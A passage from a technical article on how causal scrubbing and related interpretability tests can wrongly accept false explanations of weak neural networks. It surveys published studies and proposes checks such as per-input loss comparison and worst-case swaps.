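A commenter on the study pointed out that the formulas agree only if both numbers have the same sign. For 2 and −3, x0 > x1 is true, but 1/2 < −1/3 is false. If we repeat the test with the same graph and hypothesis on all pairs of nonzero whole numbers from −9 to 9, keeping the graph's own formula as the label, the percentage of loss recovered falls from 100% to about 0%.

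Breaking a hypothesis into steps can expose a wrong procedure, as with the two sorting methods mentioned earlier. Suppose a model sorts the list [3, 1, 4, 2] by quicksort. It takes the first number, 3, and separates the numbers below it (1 and 2) from the number above it (4). A researcher believes the model uses mergesort, which sorts the left half (3 and 1) and the right half (4 and 2) and then merges them. She claims one component holds the sorted left half, but it holds the numbers below 3. The program may then replace this component's activation with its activation on [3, 1, 5, 4], which has the same left half. Only 1 is below 3 on that list, so 2 disappears from the output and the loss goes up.

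Extra steps in a hypothesis don't always help. For the graph with reciprocals, a researcher could claim that one component holds x0, another holds x1, and a third compares them. The first two components actually hold 1/x0 and 1/x1, but two inputs have the same x0 exactly when they have the same 1/x0. The program therefore makes only harmless swaps, and the hypothesis still passes on positive numbers.

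Scheurer and colleagues conclude that an explanation should reassure us no more than the worst mechanism compatible with it would. They recommend more specific hypotheses, since a claim about every neuron is compatible with few or no other mechanisms.

### A shortcut that works on the training data

Causal scrubbing also cannot tell apart two features that always occur together in the dataset, a closely related limit that Redwood Research acknowledges. This matters for models that fail on new data, because such models often fail because they learned a shortcut.

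An invented model labels photographs as "cow" or "camel". Half the training pictures show cows on grass, and half show camels on sand. The model ignores the animal and answers "cow" whenever the picture shows grass. A researcher proposes the one-node hypothesis that the model recognises the animal. The table shows what happens as the share of pictures with the unusual background rises equally for cows and camels. The loss is the error rate.

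| Pictures with the unusual background | Original loss | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered | Answers changed by scrubbing | Loss recovered with the model's own answers as labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (training data) | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% | 2% | 96% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100% | 18% | 64% |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 100% | 42% | 16% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

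On the training data, the false hypothesis passes because grouping the pictures by animal is the same as grouping them by background. A second test on shifted data does not expose it, because the usual score is always 100% for a one-node hypothesis that the model computes the correct label.

Using the model's own answers as labels exposes the error once the data contain enough unusual backgrounds. When these make up 1% of the data, the hypothesis still scores 96%, just above the 95% that one of Redwood's authors would have been inclined to accept as basically correct. Redwood says that partially correct hypotheses often confuse two highly correlated features, and that how much this matters depends on the kind of reliability needed. The confusion is decisive when the goal is to predict what the model does with a cow on a beach.

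If all the backgrounds are unusual, the model gets every picture wrong and the hypothesis passes both comparisons, because animal and background are again perfectly correlated, but in reverse. Testing on data where the model fails is therefore not enough. The data have to include both pictures where the two features agree and pictures where they disagree.

The researcher can also split each picture into animal and background and hypothesize, more specifically, that the background is unimportant. The program then combines the animal from one picture with the background from a random one. The model's answer follows the random background and is right only half the time, so the hypothesis recovers 0% even on the training data, which contain no cow on sand. Redwood's limit therefore applies when the hypothesis lets the program swap only whole inputs, or when both features depend on the same parts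 of the input.

However, a failure on such composite pictures is harder to interpret, because even a model that recognises animals might do badly on pictures unlike anything in its training data. One of Redwood's authors raised this concern when a reader suggested adding swaps that should change the model's behaviour and checking that they do. They thought something like this might be a good idea, but warned that the swaps could push the model so far from its usual inputs that a correct hypothesis would fail.

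Rare inputs cause a further problem. If the dataset contains only one picture of a cow on sand, causal scrubbing can't test a claim that the model treats this combination as a special case, as in Redwood's example of names in web text. Redwood notes that the problem goes away if researchers can generate new inputs with the required property instead of searching the dataset for them. This is easy for cows on sand, but much harder when nobody knows which unusual combination causes the model to fail.

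### Models that learned one of two rules

Researchers have trained models in which two rules coincide in this way. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a parenthesis task with an ambiguous rule and found that observing a model's attention patterns could predict its behaviour on a different kind of string. A larger follow-up, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), describes 270 small transformers trained on the task.

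Half of the training strings were correctly nested, and the other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could therefore classify them perfectly by checking the nesting or just by counting. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then used 1,000 strings with equal counts but incorrect nesting, such as ")(", to see which rule each model followed. Most models fell into two clusters, one for each rule.

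Causal scrubbing on the original strings couldn't have separated these clusters with one-node hypotheses. "The model counts" and "the model checks the nesting" divide those strings into the same two groups, so both hypotheses would get the same near-perfect score on every model. Splitting the input wouldn't help, because both rules depend on the whole string. The 1,000 new strings wouldn't be enough on their own either, because they all have equal counts and none is correctly nested. Each hypothesis therefore puts them all in one group, and a model that follows either rule gives every string the same answer.

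A mixture of old and new strings does distinguish the rules. Suppose one third of the strings are nested, one third have equal counts but aren't nested, and one third have unequal counts. If the model counts, the false hypothesis that it checks nesting lets the program swap strings between the last two groups, which changes a third of all answers. The loss against the correct nesting labels is 1/3 both before and after the swaps, so we again have to compare the answers themselves.

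A few models formed a third cluster. On the new strings, they looked only at the first symbol and answered "true" if it was an opening parenthesis. They can't have relied on this rule for the original strings, because it would be right only 75% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that these models learned the rule early in training and later suppressed it on familiar strings, but not on unfamiliar ones. If so, a researcher could have a completely true explanation of how such a model handles the original data and still mispredict its answers on the new data. One of the commenters quoted earlier feared that leftover circuits of this kind would be fairly common.

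The study also tested how well an ablation's effect on familiar data predicts its effect on unfamiliar data. The researchers forced every attention head to attend equally to all earlier positions. This reduced accuracy on the original kind of string by an average of 0.6 percentage points but had large effects on the new strings. Across models, the effects on the two kinds of string had a correlation of only 0.24.

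Some heads track the places in a string where more parentheses have closed than opened, and models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule. Surprisingly, ablating one type of these heads made the models better at applying the rule to the new strings. The attention pattern of these heads indicated which rule a model had learned, even though the heads interfered with applying it.

This is only indirect evidence about causal scrubbing, because uniform attention is a cruder intervention than resampling and might miss effects that resampling would detect. The models are also tiny. Still, the study shows that a component can have almost no measurable effect on one dataset and a large effect on another, even in models that are nearly always right on the first dataset.

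### Do good explanations carry over to new data?

Comparing outputs on the original data doesn't solve the problem. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in text with 20 types of bracket. They then simplified the keys and queries of the second layer's attention head, as researchers often do to make a model readable, and checked how often the simplified model made the same prediction as the original.

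When the researchers simplified the model by keeping only the four strongest directions in its keys and queries, the simplified and original models agreed almost 100% of the time on bracket structures from the training data. On new structures, the original model remained almost perfect, but the simplified one often gave different answers. Anyone who took the simplified model as an explanation of the original would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

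Another simplification, in which the researchers made the head attend only to the highest-scoring position, had the opposite effect. On brackets nested more deeply than in training, the simplified model was slightly more accurate than the original, so it would have hidden some of the original's failures.

The gap also appeared in models trained on Java programs to predict the next character of code. When the researchers simplified one head, which seems to be an induction head, the simplified model agreed with the original on 75% of characters in repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in other programming languages. Testing on more deeply nested Java code produced no clear gap.

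A likely reason is that simplification keeps whatever the model represents most strongly, which may be enough for familiar inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a small example. When the researchers kept only the two strongest components of a network's representations, the network still identified an easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on a hard one. It needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard feature. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that an explainer fitted to a toy network's original data became steadily less faithful as the data moved further from the original.

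Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found more encouraging evidence. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, they tested whether a known mechanism can help predict a language model's mistakes on altered prompts. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, including indirect object identification.

For this task, the model has to work out whether the right answer is the first or the second name in the sentence. Huang and colleagues first located the activations that carry this information on ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly. To test an altered prompt, they copied the activations at the same locations from its run into runs on several ordinary prompts. If the altered prompt's answer was the second name, the model should then give the second name on the ordinary prompts. The more often this worked, the more likely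 they considered it that the model had answered the altered prompt correctly.

The measure of success is the probability that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table compares the best version of this check with the best version of a simpler method, which uses the probability the model gives its own answer.

| Prompts for indirect object identification | Model's accuracy | Checking the mechanism | Using the model's confidence |
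|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.999 | 0.935 |
| Names in another language | 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 |
| Rephrased | 71% | 0.816 | 0.650 |

Across the five tasks and ten kinds of alteration, checking the mechanism was the best method in eight cases, with an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. It did worse where the researchers knew only part of the mechanism. On multiple-choice questions with altered option symbols, it scored 0.765, while a classifier trained on the activations at the prompt's last token scored 0.784.

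An explanation found where a model succeeds can help predict where it will fail. But Huang and colleagues checked the mechanism again on every altered prompt, using swaps that should change the model's answer in a specific way. A causal scrubbing score from the ordinary prompts is a single number, so it can't be used to predict which altered prompts the model will get wrong.

The alterations also left the task unchanged, so a model with the right rule should have kept answering correctly. The only question was whether a known mechanism still worked. In the parenthesis study, by contrast, the new strings separated two rules that had been indistinguishable, and Li and colleagues found that ablation on the original strings poorly predicted what would happen on the new ones.

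A mechanism can pass a causal test and still be of little use for predicting the model's mistakes. Huang and colleagues found that some activations in early layers had strong, predictable effects on the output but were poor predictors of whether the answer was right. They think the model computes these quantities easily whether its answer is right or wrong, and that its mistakes happen at a later step.

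## Has the problem been found in trained networks?

Nobody appears to have tested for the problem directly in trained networks. Scheurer and colleagues considered the setting realistic because neural networks often generalise poorly, but they built all their examples by hand. They asked for a more extensive evaluation on more realistic models, and as of October 2026 nobody seems to have published one. A model's poor performance only makes a false acceptance possible. To find out how often one happens, researchers would need trained networks with known mechanisms and a range of error rates. They could then write many wrong hypotheses about each network and count how many pass.

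An easier version of the experiment could use GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found that adding a sentence that repeats the right name makes the model prefer the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% without it. Using causal scrubbing to test the same wrong hypotheses with and without the added sentence would show whether they score better when the model performs worse.

Few people run the full test, which is one reason for the gap. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduces the circuit-finding program ACDC, describes causal scrubbing as impractical for somewhat complicated hypotheses because the number of paths grows exponentially. ACDC tests only hypotheses in which each path either matters or doesn't. Components that matter keep their own activations, and all the others take theirs from a single second input. This test cannot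 detect a mistake about what information a component carries, because the hypothesis doesn't specify that information. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), a later simplification of causal scrubbing also dropped the requirement to explain every node.

The closest evidence comes from a few scrubbing experiments on fairly accurate networks, and from work that applied a related method to networks that cannot do the task at all.

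### The name circuit in GPT-2 small

Alexandre Variengien, one of the researchers who found the circuit for indirect object identification, later tested it with causal scrubbing. He replaced the activations on every path outside the circuit with activations from a sentence that had the same template but random names.

The first experiment restricted only the attention heads. It left the MLPs (the layers that process each position in the text separately) intact on every path, because the original study had treated them as black boxes. The second, stricter experiment preserved only the direct connections between heads inside the circuit, although it left many of the paths leading into the circuit intact.

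| Test of the circuit | Average logit difference kept | Standard deviation across sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation, in the original study | 87% | not given here |
| Scrubbing, MLPs intact on every path | 50% | 57 points |
| Scrubbing, only direct connections between heads | 22% | 64 points |

With 100 sentences, the standard error of each scrubbed average is about 6 points, so chance cannot explain the drop from 87%. The spread is also large enough that, if the values roughly follow a bell curve, the scrubbed model ranks the wrong name above the right one on about a fifth of the sentences in the first experiment and over a third in the second.

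Variengien suspected that resampling does more damage here than mean ablation. Causal scrubbing is also stricter because it selects paths rather than whole components. In the original test, a head inside the circuit could still receive useful information along a path that the explanation didn't mention. Variengien's best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the behaviour, but that many other paths matter and are hard to describe briefly. The results lowered Variengien's opinion of the explanation, but not enough for Variengien to strongly question the original claims.

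This is the opposite of a false acceptance, since causal scrubbing gave a low score to an explanation that had done well on an easier test. It is also some evidence about cancellation, because the logit difference has no upper limit, so gains on some sentences could have offset any amount of damage on others, and they clearly didn't. But a model that is often wrong might behave differently, since GPT-2 small almost always prefers the right name on these sentences and we would therefore expect most disturbances to hurt it.

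### Two networks with secret labels

Stephen Casper trained two small networks on secret labelling rules and challenged other researchers to work out the rules from the networks. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* explains that the purpose was to test interpretability on problems the solvers had not chosen. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked on both challenges and used causal scrubbing to check their explanations.

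The first network sorts images of handwritten digits into two classes and classifies 95.58% of test images correctly. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn conclude that the network compares each image with a particular picture of the digit 1, and puts the image in class 1 if it closely resembles the picture or its negative, and in class 0 otherwise. They divided the 200 neurons in one layer into 48 that detect the picture, 31 that detect the negative and 121 that do nothing.

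To scrub this hypothesis, they replaced the activations of all 200 neurons:

- A detector that should be active received its activation on an image with a similar resemblance score.
- A detector that should be inactive received its activation on another image where it should be inactive.
- A useless neuron received its activation on a random image.

The network kept 93% to 94% of its answers as long as the similar images' scores differed by no more than about 1%. The researchers treated the remaining 6% or so as behaviour their hypothesis doesn't explain.

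Heimersheim and Hobbhahn compared the scrubbed answers with the network's original answers, so the network's errors couldn't have masked a poor hypothesis. Such a hypothesis also couldn't easily have scored 94%. Their rule puts about 31,000 images in one class and 29,000 in the other, so completely random swaps would preserve only about half of the answers.

The error rate did matter when they judged the labelling rule itself. Their rule agrees with the network on 96.2% of images, and they thought the network's own mistakes could plausibly account for the rest. Even the correct rule would disagree with the network wherever the network is wrong. Casper confirmed their solution, although his rule used a different formula. He labelled the images by their pixel-by-pixel distance from the picture, with small and large distances in class 1 and medium distances in class 0.

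The two formulas are almost equivalent. Let x be the brightness of a pixel in the image and c the brightness of the same pixel in the picture, both between 0 and 1. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's score adds up x(c − 1/2) over all pixels. If either x or c is exactly 0 or 1, then

|x − c| = c − 2x(c − 1/2)

The distance therefore falls as the score rises, and the formulas can differ only at pixels that are grey in both pictures. This is a real example of the problem with reciprocals described earlier. Causal scrubbing could hardly have shown which formula the network uses, because the formulas sort nearly all images the same way.

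### A more accurate and a less accurate version

The second network is a one-layer transformer that takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and answers 0 or 1. It is right on 98.6% of the 12,769 possible inputs. In a second post on the challenges, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argue that two directions in its activations act as yes-or-no filters, and that the network answers 1 only if both give "yes". They also studied a simplified version in which every attention head always uses its average attention pattern. This version is only 92.9% accurate, which means they tried the same hypothesis on a stronger and a weaker model.

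This time they measured accuracy against the true labels, which makes cancellation possible.

| What the program replaced | Accuracy of the full network | Accuracy of the simplified network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.6% | 92.9% |
| Everything outside the two directions | 97.1% | 91.2% |
| Everything outside three directions | 99.3% | 92.6% |
| Everything outside the two directions, and each filter's exact value | 94.1% | 89.1% |
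| Everything the hypothesis permits | 94.1% | 88.8% |

The researchers concluded that the hypothesis fits both versions well, since each lost only about 4 points of accuracy. But this loss is weaker evidence for the simplified version. The full network's error rate rose from 1.4% to 5.9%, so scrubbing changed between 4.5% and 7.3% of its answers. The simplified network's error rate rose from 7.1% to 11.2%, so scrubbing could have changed between 4.1% and 18.3% of its answers. Narrowing this range would require directly comparing the network's answers with and without scrubbing.

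The 99.3% for the full network is odd, because it is higher than the original accuracy. If it is correct, replacing the activations outside three directions removed at least half of the network's mistakes. Scrubbing would then have improved a trained network, though by too little to hide more than a minor omission.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn don't explain the figure, and it may come from an error in the measurement or the table. Replacing noise with other noise of the same size should change which inputs the network gets wrong, not halve the number of mistakes. The same replacement also made the simplified network slightly worse.

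### Swaps that should change the answer

Causal abstraction also tests explanations by swapping activations. A researcher writes down an algorithm and pairs each of its intermediate variables with a part of the network. She then runs the network on one input, but replaces the activations of one of these parts with those from a second input. She replaces the value of the matching variable in the algorithm in the same way and checks whether the two outputs match. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and the share of swaps that produce a match is the interchange intervention accuracy.

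For instance, suppose a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to". An algorithm for this task could have one variable that records whether the sentence repeats the first or the second name. This sentence repeats the second, so the algorithm answers "Juana". If we take the variable's value from a sentence that repeats the first name, the algorithm answers "Kristi", and the network should do the same.

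Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the average performance unchanged, and it never compares the network's output with the interpretation's. A review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), ranks full causal abstraction as the strictest of three related tests and causal scrubbing as the most permissive. The third test, ranked between them, checks whether the network and the explanation agree one step after each swap.

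### Random networks that pass

Even the stricter framework can accept a false explanation if researchers have enough freedom in how they pair the algorithm with the network. They often pass the activations through a reversible function called an alignment map and pair the algorithm's variables with the resulting coordinates rather than with sets of neurons. They then swap some of these coordinates and convert them back into activations. They train the map so that the network's answers after the swaps match the algorithm's. Most studies allow only linear maps, which assume that the network represents each variable along directions in its activations.

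In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined what happens without that restriction. They proved that a suitable map exists between any algorithm and any network under certain assumptions, such as that the activations retain enough information to identify the input and that every possible answer is reachable from some activations. The proof also assumes that the network solves the task, but their experiments included networks that don't.

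They tested the algorithm for names on Pythia, a family of open language models, using flexible non-linear maps:

| Network | Can it do the task? | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia with random weights, 31 million to 410 million parameters | No | 100% |
| Trained Pythia with 31 million or 70 million parameters | No | High, but lower than with random weights |
| Trained Pythia with 410 million parameters | Yes | Nearly 100% |

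A network with random weights has not learned an algorithm for identifying names, so its perfect score cannot mean that it uses one. The team got a similar result on a simpler task, deciding whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal. With the most complex map, a small random network scored above 80%.

A network that gives wrong answers can score 100% because the map only has to work after a swap. Without a swap, the activations pass through the map and back unchanged, so the network performs as badly as before. After a swap, the coordinates come partly from one sentence and partly from another, and the network may never produce this combination on its own. The map can convert this combination into any activations, including ones that lead to the desired name.

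With 100 sentences, for example, there are 9,900 ways to combine one sentence with a different one. A flexible enough map could do the task in place of the network, producing the desired answer for all 9,900 combinations even if the network gets all 100 original sentences wrong.

One further experiment supports this account. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used different names from those used to train the map, apparently because the map had memorised how to handle particular names. However, even a non-linear map reached only around 50% accuracy on the vector task for an algorithm that first copies one of the inputs. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map being too small.

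Linear maps gave more sensible results. For the model with 410 million parameters, their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to 100% only at the end of training. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. But linear maps are not fully reliable either. They sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that these maps may also learn part of the task.

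### What carries over to causal scrubbing

These results show that a trained or random network can pass a causal test with a false explanation. The cause is a flexible map rather than cancellation. Such a map also fits networks that perform well, and the small trained models that failed the task were harder to fit than random ones, so poor performance doesn't explain the false passes.

This failure doesn't arise directly in ordinary causal scrubbing, because a researcher writes the hypothesis by hand and no program trains a map. However, the rules would permit such a map. The researcher may rewrite the model's graph in any way that leaves its output unchanged, which includes applying a reversible map and then undoing it. If a program chose the rewrite, causal scrubbing could have the same weakness.

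Causal scrubbing compares scrubbed performance with original performance, which gives it one protection that interchange intervention accuracy lacks. If a map made a random network give the right name after every swap, the scrubbed loss would be far below the original loss, and the hypothesis would fail a two-sided comparison. But this protection would disappear if someone trained the map to reproduce the original average loss instead.

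A random network can also pass causal scrubbing without any map. As in the XOR example, its loss is already about the same as the randomised baseline, so swapping its answers barely changes the loss.

Several explanations of the same network may also pass. Sutter and colleagues cite 2025 work by Méloux and colleagues showing that many algorithms can fit a single network, much as both ways of comparing reciprocals passed causal scrubbing. A high score for one explanation is therefore not evidence against untested alternatives.

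### How common is false acceptance?

Redwood Research, which developed causal scrubbing, mostly had trouble getting high scores. Its explanations of the parenthesis checker and the induction heads lost a substantial share of the performance, and Variengien's results were even lower. Shlegeris thought Redwood's low scores were deserved. If wrong explanations easily got perfect scores in practice, researchers who tried many imperfect explanations would probably have seen more perfect scores.

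This is reasonable evidence that false acceptance is uncommon on accurate models, but we can infer little from it about weak ones. By the limit derived earlier, gains could hide almost no damage on the parenthesis checker, at most 1.4 points on the full transformer in Casper's second challenge, and at most 7.1 points on the simplified version. Researchers tend to study tasks that a model does well, so they have mostly used causal scrubbing where cancellation is least likely.

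False acceptances are also easy to miss, because researchers look for a mistake after a low score but usually stop looking after a high one. The clearest warning from a trained network comes from the hand-found circuit in GPT-2 small. Zhang and colleagues found that it was accurate on average but mostly wrong where the model fails. They used mean ablation, though, so their result doesn't show causal scrubbing failing.

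How often this happens with causal scrubbing probably depends on what the hypothesis leaves out. If it leaves out something that helps the model, the loss will often rise even when the model is weak. A perfect score then usually requires equal gains elsewhere, which would be a coincidence unless a program had searched for them. The constant-offset example, which uses absolute error, is an exception.

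A hypothesis that leaves out a mechanism can pass without any coincidence if that mechanism changes the model's answers but has no average effect on performance. Weak models can contain more such mechanisms, so these false acceptances may be common on them, though nobody has counted them yet.

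## Which checks catch a false acceptance?

A researcher who gets a high score on a weak model can check it in six steps, roughly in order of effort:

1. Report the original loss, the loss of a constant guess and the randomised baseline.
2. Compare the losses input by input.
3. Compare the scrubbed model's outputs with the original model's.
4. Look for the worst swaps that the hypothesis permits.
5. Score rival hypotheses.
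6. Repeat the test on other data.

No check catches every false acceptance. In the comments under Redwood Research's appendix, the commenter who defended using the loss said that if a circuit does well on one metric and badly on all the others, the researcher has probably overfitted to that metric.

The table applies these checks, and two related ones, to the hand-built examples by Scheurer and colleagues. In the XOR example, the model returns the first bit, and the false hypothesis is that it returns the second. In the sum example, the answer is always 2 too high, and the false hypothesis is that the model ignores the last number. A check works if it gives the false hypothesis a different value from the true one.

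| Measure | XOR, false | XOR, true | Sum, false | Sum, true | Exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | neither |
| Average squared loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 | the sum |
| Average change in the loss of each run | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | both |
| Average distance from the model's own output | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | both |
| Loss with the worst permitted swap for each input | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | both |
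| Highest loss after an adversary adds detail | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | XOR |
| Loss on inputs the model gets right | 0.5 | 0 | no data | no data | XOR |
| Loss after changing the mix of inputs | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2 | 2 | XOR |

### The original loss and two baselines

These figures show how much a good score could miss, but they don't test the hypothesis. In the XOR example, all three are 0.5, so a hypothesis that keeps the loss at 0.5 has only matched chance performance.

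The sum example looks less worrying. The original loss is 2 and the randomised baseline is 6. Always answering 13 or 14, the middle of the range, gives an average error of 4.1, so the model clearly does better than a constant guess. But the limit derived earlier still allows gains to hide damage of up to 2, half the distance between the original loss and the randomised baseline.

Calculating these figures takes almost no work. If the loss can't go below 0 and the original loss is much smaller than the effect of any omission the researcher cares about, cancellation can't have hidden such an omission. For a weak model, she needs the other steps.

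### Losses input by input

A commenter on the study by Scheurer and colleagues asked about comparing the losses before averaging them:

- usual comparison: |average original loss − average scrubbed loss|
- input by input: average of |original loss − scrubbed loss|

In both examples, scrubbing changes the loss in half of the runs, by 1 for XOR and by 2 for the sum, so the average size of the change is 0.5 and 1 instead of 0. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at individual samples, and report that researchers at Redwood had started doing so. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also warns that aggregate scores can hide a circuit's failures on individual inputs. The check takes little extra computation because the program already calculates the individual losses.

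The researcher should take the absolute value of the change in error for each run before averaging. Suppose the last number in the sum example could also be 0. On a list that ends in 0, the permitted swaps give errors of 1, 2 and 3. Their average is 2, the same as the error before scrubbing, so averaging the runs for each input first would hide the changes.

Plain differences are also safer than percentages. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* finds that a circuit can look very unfaithful on a sample just because the full model's effect there is small, and treats this as an artefact of the metric. For instance, if the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.05, their ratio is 5, although they differ by only 0.04. Summing the effects over all samples before dividing avoids this, but it lets errors on different samples cancel again.

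Another commenter suggested summarising the damage with a Bayesian version of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether increases outweigh decreases. The test would miss both examples because their increases and decreases are equally large and equally common.

Even a run-by-run comparison misses changes from one wrong answer to another that is equally wrong. If the offset in the sum example were 1, replacing a +1 with a −1 would move the answer from 1 too high to 1 too low, leaving the size of the error at 1. The average change in loss would be only 0.5, although scrubbing would move the outputs as far as before.

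Such changes can also leave the loss the same on every input. Suppose a model labels photos of animals and is right on all the sharp ones, which make up 60% of the data. The rest are blurry photos of sheep. The model calls half of these "cow" because the ground is brown and the other half "horse" because the ground is green. A researcher claims that the ground doesn't matter in blurry photos, so the program swaps the blurry photos with each other. This changes half of the answers on blurry photos, or 20% of all answers, but every changed answer was wrong before and is still wrong.

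When the loss is error rate, a change in the model's output can go undetected only in runs where the model is wrong both before and after scrubbing. Such changes can affect at most 1% of runs for a 99% accurate model, but up to 40% for a 60% accurate one.

Log loss has a similar blind spot, since scrubbing can move probability among the wrong tokens without affecting it.

### Only the inputs the model gets right

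Another way to prevent cancellation is to scrub only on inputs that the model gets right. The error rate then starts at 0, so scrubbing has no mistakes to remove. In the XOR example, the remaining inputs are 00 and 10. Both have 0 as their second bit, so the false hypothesis lets the program swap them, and the loss rises from 0 to 0.5. In the sum example, the model is never right, so no inputs remain to test.

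The same thing happens with trained models. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models balance parentheses, does not search for a circuit when a model has zero accuracy on a sub-task. This leaves out 6 of the 28 combinations of model and sub-task, including the hardest sub-task for all four sizes of GPT-2.

Even when enough data remain, discarding the errors restricts the test to inputs the model gets right. If a model outputs the first bit and only 00 and 10 remain, its outputs match XOR, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that it computes XOR.

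Some of the remaining answers may also be lucky guesses. A model that knows the answers to 20% of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest is right 60% of the time, but two thirds of its right answers are guesses.

### Comparing outputs

The researcher can catch changes from one wrong answer to another by using the original model's outputs as the labels, which takes little extra computation. With these labels, the sum example gives 1 even if the offset is 1, and the photo example gives an error rate of 20%.

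A simpler version for language models checks only whether the preferred answer stays the same. Zhang and colleagues do this for circuits by comparing the highest-ranked answer from a fixed set of candidates. The result is easy to interpret, but the check misses any shift in probability too small to change the highest-ranked answer.

The main drawback is that the hypothesis must also account for noise, which those at Redwood who defended using the loss objected to. A researcher who deliberately leaves some noise out of the hypothesis has to judge whether that noise is large enough to explain the disagreement.

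### The worst permitted swaps

Causal scrubbing chooses swaps at random, but if a hypothesis is exactly right about what the model computes, the model's output should stay the same under any swap the hypothesis permits. Buck Shlegeris therefore suggested in a comment looking for the permitted swaps that make the hypothesis look worst.

One version chooses the worst swap separately for each reference input, so improvements from some swaps can't cancel out damage from others. In the XOR example, every input has a permitted swap that produces the wrong answer, so the loss rises from 0.5 to 1. In the sum example, the error rises from 2 to 4 on lists that end in −1. It stays at 2 on lists that end in +1, because the only swap that changes the answer improves it. The average error is therefore 3.

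Scheurer and colleagues thought a worst-case test would avoid the failures in their examples, but expected it to be less smooth and to give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is. The search can also take a lot of compute. A hypothesis with five activations to replace and ten candidates for each has 100,000 combinations per reference input. The search may also choose the same extreme input repeatedly, so the activations no longer have their usual mixture of values.

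A search for the highest loss still misses the photo example, because every permitted swap replaces one wrong answer with another. A search for the largest change in output catches it.

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for such changes in three published circuits from small language models. One performs indirect object identification, another completes a range of years with a later year, and the third predicts the next parameter in a Python function's documentation. For a million pairs of inputs, they replaced the activations of components outside the circuit with those from the second input, then measured the KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and the circuit.

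| Circuit | Second input | Average | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | same place and object | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Names | any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python parameters | same except for parameter names | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Python parameters | any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Years | same event and century | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Years | any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

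The circuit for names has an average divergence of 0.59, from which a reader could not easily tell that the divergence can reach 8.83. Many of its worst failures involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such sentences. Bad cases can therefore suggest what is missing from an explanation. The circuit for years did much better, and its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

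A researcher can use a random sample to estimate how common bad cases are, but not to find the true worst case. If 5% of runs were worse than some level, the chance that 59 random runs would all miss them is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. After 59 independent runs, she can therefore be 95% confident that no more than 5% of all runs are worse than the worst one she saw. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that about 31,000 runs are enough to put an upper limit on the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence.

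Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use proof instead of sampling. They combine the model and a circuit into one larger network. A neural network verifier then checks that the two outputs stay within a set distance of each other for every activation that the omitted components could take over a continuous range of inputs. Differences can't cancel out across replacements, because the limit applies to each one separately. They report that even tiny perturbations break circuits found by sampling, but their experiments cover only standard vision models.

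### An adversary who adds detail

Redwood Research proposed a different worst-case test called adversarial validation. An opponent adds detail to a hypothesis, and the researcher checks whether the predicted score changes considerably. If it does, the original hypothesis left out something important.

The researcher adds the detail by forming the join of her hypothesis and the opponent's, which permits a swap only if both hypotheses permit it. Equivalently, each node of the joined interpretation holds a pair of values, one from each hypothesis. If she claims that a component computes whether z2 > 3 and her opponent claims it computes whether z3 is even, the program may swap only inputs that agree on both.

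In the XOR example, the opponent could add that the first bit matters when the second bit is 1. The program can then no longer swap 01 and 11, so the model's mistakes on these inputs remain. It still swaps 00 and 10, which introduces errors, so the loss rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the opponent instead adds that the first bit matters when the second bit is 0, the loss falls to 0.25. The loss for the true hypothesis would stay at 0.5 whatever the opponent added.

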